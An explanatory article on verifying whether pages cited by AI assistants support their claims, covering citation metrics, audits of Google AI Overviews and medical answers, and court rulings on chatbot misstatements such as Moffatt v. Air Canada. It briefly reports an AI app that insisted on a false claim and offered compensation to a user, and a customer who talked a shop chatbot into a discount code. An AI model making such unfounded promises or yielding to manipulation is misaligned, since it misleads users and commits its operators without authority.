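# Checking AI Citations Before Delivery: Does the Cited Page Support the Claim?

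## What a citation check is

AI assistants and AI search tools often attach links as evidence for what they write. Readers can open a linked page to verify a statement, but sometimes the page does not support it. A citation check automatically tests whether each linked page supports the statement it is attached to. It runs after the assistant drafts an answer and before the user sees it.

A claim is one statement in an answer that a source could show to be true or false. The cited page is the web page or document page that the answer links to for that claim. The verifier is the model or program that decides whether the page supports the claim.

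### How an assistant comes to attach a link

Assistants that cite sources usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and a generator, typically a large language model, writes the answer from them (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?*). The documents may come from a company's own files or the open web.

Google's developer documentation describes the web version. An application sends the user's question to the Gemini model. If a search could improve the answer, the model generates and runs one or more queries, then writes a response from the results. The application receives the text with annotations. In Google's example, the question is who won Euro 2024, and the answer has two sentences. One annotation links characters 0 to 56, about Spain beating England, to an Al Jazeera page. Another links characters 57 to 124, about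 Spain's record fourth title, to a UEFA page. Each annotation contains a web address, a page title and two character positions, but not the passage that supports the sentence, so a reader has to open the UEFA page to check whether it mentions a fourth title.

OpenAI's search tool works in much the same way, and its documentation adds that a model often consults more pages than it cites. The model then attaches a few of those pages to particular sentences, and this step can go wrong even when the search went well.

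A citation can go wrong when the model answers from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The search has returned two documents, one naming Berlin as the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model already has the answer from its training, so it can write "Berlin" without using either document and then pick a citation by something as shallow as a matching word. Both documents contain that word, so the model may link to the nightlife page, giving the user a true sentence with a link that does not support it.

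Some evidence suggests that citing works this way, at least in one small model. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the citation appear or disappear. For a question like "What is the capital of Uganda?", changing the activation at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the parts that mattered most. So whether the model cited the document depended largely on whether the document and question shared a name, and citing was partly separate from producing the answer. This may not hold for much larger models or for questions that need more than one fact.

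In other cases the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) use the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date but doesn't cite the document about the capital, they call it a citation failure. If it answers "1960", that is a response failure, because no combination of the documents supports the answer. The difference matters for repair, which means changing the claim or its citation so that the two agree. A checker can repair the first answer by adding the missing citation, but has to change the date in the second.

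An answer can also distort the page it cites. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe answers that take a claim from the cited page but drop a critical qualifier, reverse the claim, or add surrounding context that changes its meaning. These errors are harder to spot than an invented source because the cited page exists and opens.

### What counts as support

The usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", comes from a Google paper, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this standard, a page P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

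The test has two steps. The first is to add the context the claim depends on. A reader can't check "He was 25 years old" by itself, but in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The second step is to compare this fuller claim with the page. Rashkin and colleagues use a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, which counts as support.

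Checkers have to judge how much inference to allow between the cited page and the claim. For example, three film running times that add up to 558 minutes support a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those three films are the trilogy. Because of edge cases like this, Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example.

The standard is strict about distortion. Annotators had to reject a whole text if any part of it worded the source misleadingly, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. The standard does not test whether the source is true, so a page full of errors can support a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures. Under this standard, a page supports a claim if a reader who had only that page would conclude that the claim matches its content.

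A claim can fail this test in two ways. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, separate them with examples built around Microsoft's New Bing search engine:

- A contradicted claim conflicts with the cited page. An answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, and the page it cited gave 3.81%.
- An unmentioned claim is one that the cited page neither confirms nor denies. An answer gave $6.34 as the price of a gallon of petrol in California, and the cited article, though relevant, did not contain the information needed to verify it.

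Yue and colleagues call the unmentioned kind "extrapolatory". Both kinds appear in live products. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited source described a loop around it without entering orbit. Another said Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned.

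Claims that the cited page contradicts and claims that it never mentions are both unsupported, but they call for different handling. When the page contradicts the claim, it usually also contains the correct information. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, for example, the airline's chatbot linked to a refund policy that contradicted its answer. When the page doesn't mention the claim, the claim may still be true, and another page may support it. Confirming that a claim is missing also takes more work, because the checker has to read the whole page, while a single passage is enough to show a contradiction.

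### Three questions a check can ask

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, test citations with three questions of rising difficulty.

**Does the link open?** A program requests the address and records whether readable content comes back. This catches pages that have disappeared and hallucinated URLs, which a model made up and which probably never existed. It also flags paywalled pages and sites that block automated visitors, even though a human reader might be able to open them.

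**Is the page on the topic?** A language model receives the claim and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and returns a yes or no with an explanation.

**Does the page support this claim?** A language model compares the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves them uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also accept facts that are merely consistent with the page, which seems a little looser than the "according to" test.

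The German unemployment page opens and is on topic, so a check that stopped there would miss the wrong figure. The gap between topic and support can be large. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 100% on working links, 93.7% on topic and 47.7% on support.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually summarize an answer's citations with two measures, citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It includes every statement about the outside world, however obvious, and excludes only things like questions to the user or the system's remarks about itself. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Using both makes either one harder to game, since an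 answer that linked every sentence to every page on the internet would have high recall but very low precision.

Suppose someone asks about an invented ferry, and the assistant drafts four sentences with five links.

| Sentence | Linked pages | Full support? | Links that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ferry runs from April to October. | Timetable (gives these months); harbour history (irrelevant) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
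| A return ticket costs £12 and bicycles travel free. | Fares page (price only); luggage page (bicycles only) | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
| Dogs may come aboard. | Conditions of carriage (ban dogs) | No | 0 of 1 |
| The crossing takes 25 minutes. | None | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five links earn credit, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The fares page and the luggage page each support only half of their sentence. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a partly supporting page earns credit if the linked pages together support the whole sentence and none does so alone.

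Liu and colleagues relied on human judges. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the scoring in a benchmark called ALCE. They used a natural language inference model, which outputs 1 if one text entails another and 0 otherwise. For recall, the model tests whether all of a sentence's cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence. For precision, a citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support or if the citation is "irrelevant", meaning that the cited passage cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining passages still support it without that passage.

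On the ferry answer, this gives the same 50% and 60%. But the two methods give different precision scores if the second sentence also cites another page with the £12 fare. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three partial pages count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Under the ALCE rule, neither fares page counts because each is unnecessary when the other is cited, so precision drops to 2/6, or 33%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support.

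The percentage also depends on whether the check counts sentences or single facts. The sentence about tickets and bicycles contains two claims. Xu and colleagues split answers into single facts before checking them. Counted that way, the ferry answer has five claims, and three are supported, which gives 60% instead of the 50% from counting sentences. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies divide text in the same way.

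The sentence about dogs contradicts its source and the one about the crossing time has no link, but both score zero on recall. The failed dogs link lowers precision from 3/4 to 3/5, while the crossing time doesn't affect precision because it has no link to count. A citation check would catch the error about dogs but would not check the crossing time, because there is no page to fetch.

### Before delivery, not after

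*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) distinguishes systems that produce text and citations in one pass from systems that draft first and then add or verify citations in a second pass. A citation check is a second pass that verifies citations. After the assistant finishes its draft, software pairs each claim with its link and fetches the page, the verifier judges whether the page supports the claim, and whatever fails goes to repair. The user sees the answer only after these steps are complete.

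The second pass can take several forms. In *FineRef* (2026), the model reviews its first attempt to find and correct two kinds of citation error, mismatch and irrelevance. Gao and colleagues used a cruder method, sampling four answers to each question and keeping the one with the best automatic recall score. With ChatGPT on one of their question sets, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some of this gain comes from selecting answers by the same score, but human judges also found the citations better.

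Most of what researchers know about bad citations comes from audits, which examine answers that a system has already delivered. Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on each of four search engines in early 2023. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026 and found that 11.0% of their claims were unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audits AI Overviews on medical questions and reports that the product has 2.5 billion users a month.

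An audit can use the same verifier as a check, but under easier conditions. Nobody is waiting for the answer, human judges can review the doubtful cases, and a few wrong verdicts barely change an average over thousands of claims. In a check, every wrong verdict affects a user. A false alarm flags a claim the page supports, and the user may lose a good sentence. A miss lets an unsupported claim reach the user with its link attached.

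Views differ on how to protect users from citations that don't support the claim. One view is that readers should check for themselves, since they have the link and can open it. Another is that software should test every cited claim before delivery, because readers cannot be counted on to do so. A third is that the model should cite correctly as it writes, leaving little for a later check to find.

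## The Air Canada refund case

In February 2024, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted it. These facts come from the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers quoted the chatbot's reply and described the page, so we can work out what a citation check would have found.

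### The chat and the refund request

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, and Rivers quoted two sentences from it. The first was a general statement that Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares. According to the second, people who need to travel immediately or "have already travelled" can get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

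The reply offered a refund after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to another page on the airline's site, titled "Bereavement travel". But under the policy on that page, the airline did not consider requests made after the customer had finished travelling.

Relying on the reply, Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars) and flew the next day. On 16 November, Moffatt paid $845.38 for a flight home on the 18th. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the 11th to ask how big the discount would be, and a representative said the bereavement fare would be about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards.

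Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and then spent months emailing the airline. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent it the screenshot. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the reply had linked to the policy page. They also said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took a claim for $880 to the tribunal.

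### How the tribunal decided

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Rivers decided the case on the documents, without an oral hearing.

The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could not claim a bereavement fare retroactively. It denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", which it said included the chatbot. It pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and relied on its Domestic Tariff, which contains contract terms for its flights.

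Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Under a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, a claimant has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada did, because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer.
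2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's representative had already conceded this by email.
3. It made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt did.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

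The best-known passage, paragraph 27, addresses Air Canada's unexplained claim that it was not liable for what the chatbot produced. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that a chatbot is interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a chatbot or a static page.

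By pointing out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, Air Canada was in effect arguing that the customer should have checked. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not. The link therefore did not protect the airline, even though it led to the correct policy. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened it.

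Moffatt won most of the money. Rivers accepted $380 as the bereavement fare for each flight, because Air Canada was best placed to know the real figure and had not supplied one. Taxes and other charges brought the reduced cost of the two flights to $979.48. Rivers subtracted this from $1,630.36, the decision's figure for what Moffatt paid (the two ticket prices add up to $10 more), and awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees took the total to $812.02. Rivers refused to give Air Canada credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

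### A citation check on the chatbot's reply

Nobody in the case ran a citation check, and the tribunal made no finding about what one would have shown. The result can only be inferred from the text Rivers quoted.

The two quoted sentences contain at least three relevant claims. The first sentence contains the link, and the decision mentions no link in the second.

| Claim in the reply | Link in the same sentence? | What the "Bereavement travel" page has on it | Result |
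| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. | Yes | The policy for these fares | Supported |
| A customer who has already travelled can still apply. | No | An exclusion of requests after travel | Contradicted |
| The customer has 90 days from the date of issue. | No | Nothing, in the part Rivers described | Unmentioned, as far as the decision shows |

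Rivers did not quote the page's wording on the first claim, but both sides agreed that the airline offers such fares, so a page setting out the policy almost certainly supports that claim.

The link in this reply worked and the page was about bereavement travel, so the reply would have passed checks for dead links and off-topic pages. A check of whether the page supported the claims could also have missed the error if it covered only sentences with links, because the reply's first sentence agrees with the page and the second has no link.

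The standard scores would not have helped much either. Citation precision for the two quoted sentences is 100%, and citation recall is 50%. Recall would also be 50% if the second sentence were true but lacked a link.

The checker finds the contradiction if it compares the whole reply with the page. This requires testing every claim against every page the reply links to, wherever the link appears. In Moffatt's case, that means one extra comparison, between the reply's offer to people who "have already travelled" and the page's exclusion of requests after travel.

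The checker also has to read the second sentence closely, because only part of it conflicts with the page. The sentence covers both people who need to travel immediately and people who have already travelled, but the exclusion, as Rivers described it, applies only to the second group. Someone who bought a full-price ticket and applied before flying might still have qualified. Moffatt applied after the flight to Toronto but a day before the flight home, and Rivers did not discuss this in the decision. A checker that tests only for broad agreement with the policy could be misled by the part that may be right. Under the "according to" standard, the sentence fails because one part misstates the page.

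This is an easy case for a citation check. The reply was short and had one relevant link, to a page on the company's own site that stated the exclusion explicitly. Air Canada treated the page as correct and the reply as misleading. Checking an answer built from a dozen outside websites would involve much more reading and reveal fewer clear contradictions.

Air Canada may also have been able to run the check long before Moffatt asked anything. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, reports that an Air Canada spokesperson said the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. Nobody established whether the chatbot's replies were prewritten, but if they were, staff could have compared each one with the policy page in advance, and again whenever either changed. A language model words each reply afresh, so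 each one has to be checked while the customer waits.

### Limits of the decision

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal settles small disputes quickly and informally, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The sum was also too small to justify much litigation.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers defined a chatbot generally as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. If the spokesperson was right, the case concerned an older kind of program, though many people have since cited *Moffatt* as a case about AI. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman notes that courts had long held companies responsible for their programmed computers. In a 1972 American case, for example, an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued. On this reading, *Moffatt* applies an old rule to a chatbot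 and offers little guidance on models whose output their operators cannot fully predict.

Sookman also regrets that Rivers gave so little explanation of why Air Canada was negligent. A company can take reasonable care and still make a wrong statement. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot to argue that it had taken such care, but it did not try. It also did not appear to rely on any disclaimer on its website. A better-prepared defendant might do both, and might also ask whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that everyone knows can make mistakes, a question Rivers did not have to answer.

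The contract defence failed for a similar reason. Air Canada said what its tariff contained but did not produce the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. We don't know whether the actual terms would have protected the airline.

Rivers also did not decide whether the chatbot's offer bound Air Canada as a contract. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about a statement, not because it had to keep a promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* examines whether a chatbot's promise binds a company, using a case in which a customer talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount code. The system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to rule. The legal question is one of apparent authority, meaning whether a company must honour its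 representative's promise when customers could reasonably believe the representative had the power to make it.

### Later rulings on chatbots

In 2026 a German court reached a similar result on a fuller record. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company whose two doctors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". A consumer association had asked the court to stop the company from making false claims about the doctors' qualifications. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on the company's website had said yes, although neither had completed specialist training.

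Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had trained it only on the company's own, accurate text. It also argued that people know AI answers can be wrong and would look at the doctors' profiles on the site. The court upheld the association's claim in full. According to the law firm MME's (2026) summary of the ruling, the chatbot is part of the company's business and not a third party, and accurate training data does not excuse false answers.

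After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from finished answers. The court based its reasoning partly on these changes, which it took as evidence that the company could control what its chatbot told customers. The filter is a crude check between writing and delivery, since it removes the word whether or not the sentence is true. A citation check would probably have classed the original answer as an unmentioned claim, because the website described some of the company's other doctors as specialists but never these two.

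DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm ruling as consistent with *Moffatt* and reads the two as an early sign that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content. These are only two cases, however, and the Hamm ruling may not stand. According to CMS's *Germany* (2026), it was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case on an AI chatbot as of October, though they think courts there could plausibly follow the Canadian reasoning.

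A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app repeated the claim, then offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system has no civil status and so cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorized it to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed.

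The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with the position in Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. It conflicts less with *Moffatt*. Both decisions require the company to be at fault, so a wrong answer alone does not make it liable. The cases also differ in that Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own refund policy to a customer, while the Chinese app was wrong about a university its company did not run.

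Evidence that the company took care may matter most, and Air Canada offered none. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that AI providers in China have so far won such cases when they could show strong controls, prominent warnings and reasonable technical safeguards, such as RAG. If courts elsewhere reason the same way, a company that checks its citations could use its records as evidence of care, but no court in these cases has ruled on that question.

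### Regulators

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a position close to the Canadian tribunal's. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, far more than the $812.02 Air Canada had to pay.

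The guidance gives the example of an AI agent that processes refunds. The CMA expects businesses to design it around customers' legal rights and the company's own terms. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers, especially for errors about time limits and amounts. Such a review could have caught the Air Canada reply, though perhaps only after some customers had acted on it. The CMA also wants testing before launch and quick fixes when problems appear, but it does not ask for an automatic check of each answer before the customer sees it.

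### The Munich ruling on links

The most useful ruling on citations is LG München I (2026), in which the Munich Regional Court I considered two of Google's AI Overviews about a publishing house. In January 2026, searches for the publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced overviews that began with "yes". They associated the publisher with subscription traps and with companies it had no connection to.

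The overviews had links, but none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The first source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher. A citation check would have found a particularly harmful kind of unmentioned claim, in which the answer attaches the page's accusation to the wrong company.

German law usually protects search engines from liability for the pages they list until someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they cannot vet the whole web. The Munich court held that this protection did not apply because Google's system had written a new text with its own wording, structure and conclusions, which made the statements Google's own. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

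Google argued, as Air Canada's representative had hinted in 2023, that users can see the links and know they should check AI output rather than trust it blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check but held that this does not normally free a speaker from liability for a false statement. It drew on German cases about people who read only a newspaper's front page. Under those cases, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, whatever the article inside adds. An overview is complete in the same way, and the ones in this case contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link to verify it.

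The links also could not have solved the problem in Munich, because the publisher's reputation depended on whether thousands of strangers would bother to check them. Moffatt was both the reader and the person who lost money, so opening the link could have prevented his loss.

The court also found that Google could examine its overviews, at least by comparing them with the pages they drew on, and that "control mechanisms" could do this. Such a comparison is close to a citation check, but the court did not require one before delivery. It left open whether the duty to examine an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had still not made the comparison.

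The judgment, an interim injunction from a regional court, bars Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reported in June that Google would challenge the injunction and regards the errors as isolated and most of its summaries as accurate.

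## The view that a link is enough because the reader can check it

Google argued in Munich that users can check the links for themselves. This failed as a legal defence, but it deserves more consideration as an approach to designing an assistant, because a link does some things that a citation check can't.

### The case for leaving the check to the reader

A reader who opens the linked page sees the evidence directly, while one who relies on a citation check gets the verdict of a second model, which also makes mistakes, and has to trust two systems instead of one. A check also makes every user wait, including those who asked something trivial or wanted only a rough idea. With links alone, everyone gets the answer at once, and people who care about it can take the time to check it.

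Readers can also judge things that a citation check leaves out. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, one of these is whether the source is adequate for what the user intends to do. A physician can judge that for a particular patient far better than a general-purpose verifier. Some physicians do work this way. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a qualitative study of American and Dutch doctors, one participant chose the AI search engine Perplexity because it shows which sources it used.

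Providers present their links as a sign of quality. In a document that Xu and colleagues quote, Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results" and says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". AI products commonly carry a short notice that answers can contain mistakes. So the user gets an answer that is probably right, a warning that it may be wrong, and a link to the evidence. "Probably right" fairly describes most individual claims, since Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of them.

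Whether this protects anyone depends on how often the pages fail and how many readers look.

### How often the linked page fails

The 89% comes from the largest recent audit. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches over 40 days from 13 March 2026, using Google's lists of trending US queries, about half of them on sport, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single claims. It then received each overview's claims together with the text of the cited pages, and gave every claim one of five labels.

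| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. Their test is lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. A reader who opened only the link nearest to a claim that passed could find nothing about it there.

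Two people reviewed samples of the model's work. Among 1,379 extracted claims they found only 24 faulty ones, though the model had also missed 273 facts. They then reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 that marked a claim as unsupported. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the page supported the claim. These results suggest that the model reads pages reliably, but the reviewers worked from the same page text as the model, so they could not have noticed if a relevant page was missing or if a page had changed since Google used it.

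The crawler skipped Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. Of the claims labelled omitted or incorrect, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one skipped page. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

That assumption favors Google more than the audit's labels allow. A cited page already contradicted roughly 1,400 of the 5,658 claims. If a skipped page supported one of these claims, its label would change from incorrect to ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. Counting only the omitted claims as supported gives about 6.7%.

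Changing pages have the opposite effect. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because weather pages had updated before the crawler reached them. Google had often reported the right temperature at the time. But this category produced only 128 overviews, so it probably changes the total by no more than about a percentage point. For trending American searches in spring 2026, 5% to 11% seems a reasonable estimate.

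That is a low rate for a single claim, but people read whole answers. The median overview contained 12 claims, and 58.1% of the overviews that the team could verify had at least one unsupported claim, though the skipped and changed pages inflate this figure too.

The errors also cluster in certain overviews. If they were spread at random, at 11% per claim and 13 claims per overview, only about 22% of overviews would have no errors. The actual share is higher, partly because some overviews are short and partly because some are much worse than others. 205 had support for fewer than half their claims, and 64 had support for none. This helps the reader a little, since finding one bad claim is a good reason to distrust the rest.

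Checking who published the source helps less. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure built from expert and public ratings of news sites. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same search pages. A different measure, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no significant difference. But they also found that source quality and the accuracy of the claims were largely independent, so an overview can cite an excellent news site and still misreport it.

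Checking where an answer comes from, as the physician who uses Perplexity does, is sensible and may well catch poor sources. But recognising a reputable name doesn't confirm that the claim is on the page.

### Medical answers

Much worse numbers often come from an older audit. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of citations in medical answers. They found that "between ~50% to 90%" of responses lacked full support from the sources they provided. Xu and colleagues mistakenly repeat this range as a percentage of statements. It is a percentage of whole responses, and one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response.

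SourceCheckup used 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, the physicians' reference UpToDate, and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and in January 2024 five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source listed in that answer.

| Model | Links that open | Statements with support | Responses with full support |
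| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude v2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Most of the 50–90% range describes models that had no web access and produced addresses from memory. Only the top row resembles an AI search tool, and there 31% of statements and 46% of responses were not fully supported. Some of these failures occurred because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its responses, a problem that search tools may no longer have.

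GPT-4 may be an unreliable judge of its own output, so Wu and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other about 85% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from the search version that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

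All five models are long out of date, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current products, but Onweller and colleagues found large gaps in support in a much newer study of 14 models working as research agents. SourceCheckup still shows why checking one link may not be enough, whatever the model. When GPT-4 with search linked to a page that opened, the page supported at least one statement in the answer about 96% of the time. A reader who clicked once and skimmed would therefore usually find something that matched, and could be reassured about an answer that also contained unsupported statements.

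The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only around 30% of its answers to the Reddit ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that forum questions are more open-ended and need material from several places. Forum questions are also closer to what patients ask, and patients are less able than doctors to notice when a page doesn't fully support an answer.

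### Do readers open the links?

Very few readers open the link to check it, at least on Google. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to tracking. In March 2025 they made 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They also stopped browsing more often after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

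The 1% is approximate because Pew didn't see the participants' screens. It reran their searches in April and compared the links it found with the next address each person had visited. It collected at most three links per summary, so it would have missed clicks on a fourth or fifth. But it also counted any click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click on the summary's link. Even allowing for both problems, the rate seems too low to rely on readers to catch errors.

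People who see summaries may also be asking different kinds of questions, for which they would rarely click a result anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tests this with a regression that controls for features of the query, and the gap in clicking remains. Its percentages match Pew's and its search pages were also collected in April 2025, so it is probably a closer analysis of the same data, not a second confirmation.

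A field experiment with more than 1,000 users provides better evidence that summaries themselves reduce clicking. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, found that AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by around 39.8% without making search more satisfying. Those results are the other obvious place to check an answer, so readers who see a summary are also less likely to check it there.

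Google disputes the more negative accounts of its effect on clicks. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics and Human Agency*, the company reported stable overall click volume from Search and a growing share of "high-quality clicks", but gave few details. Both this and Pew's figures could be true, for example if people now search more often. Google's report also doesn't show how many people click to check something.

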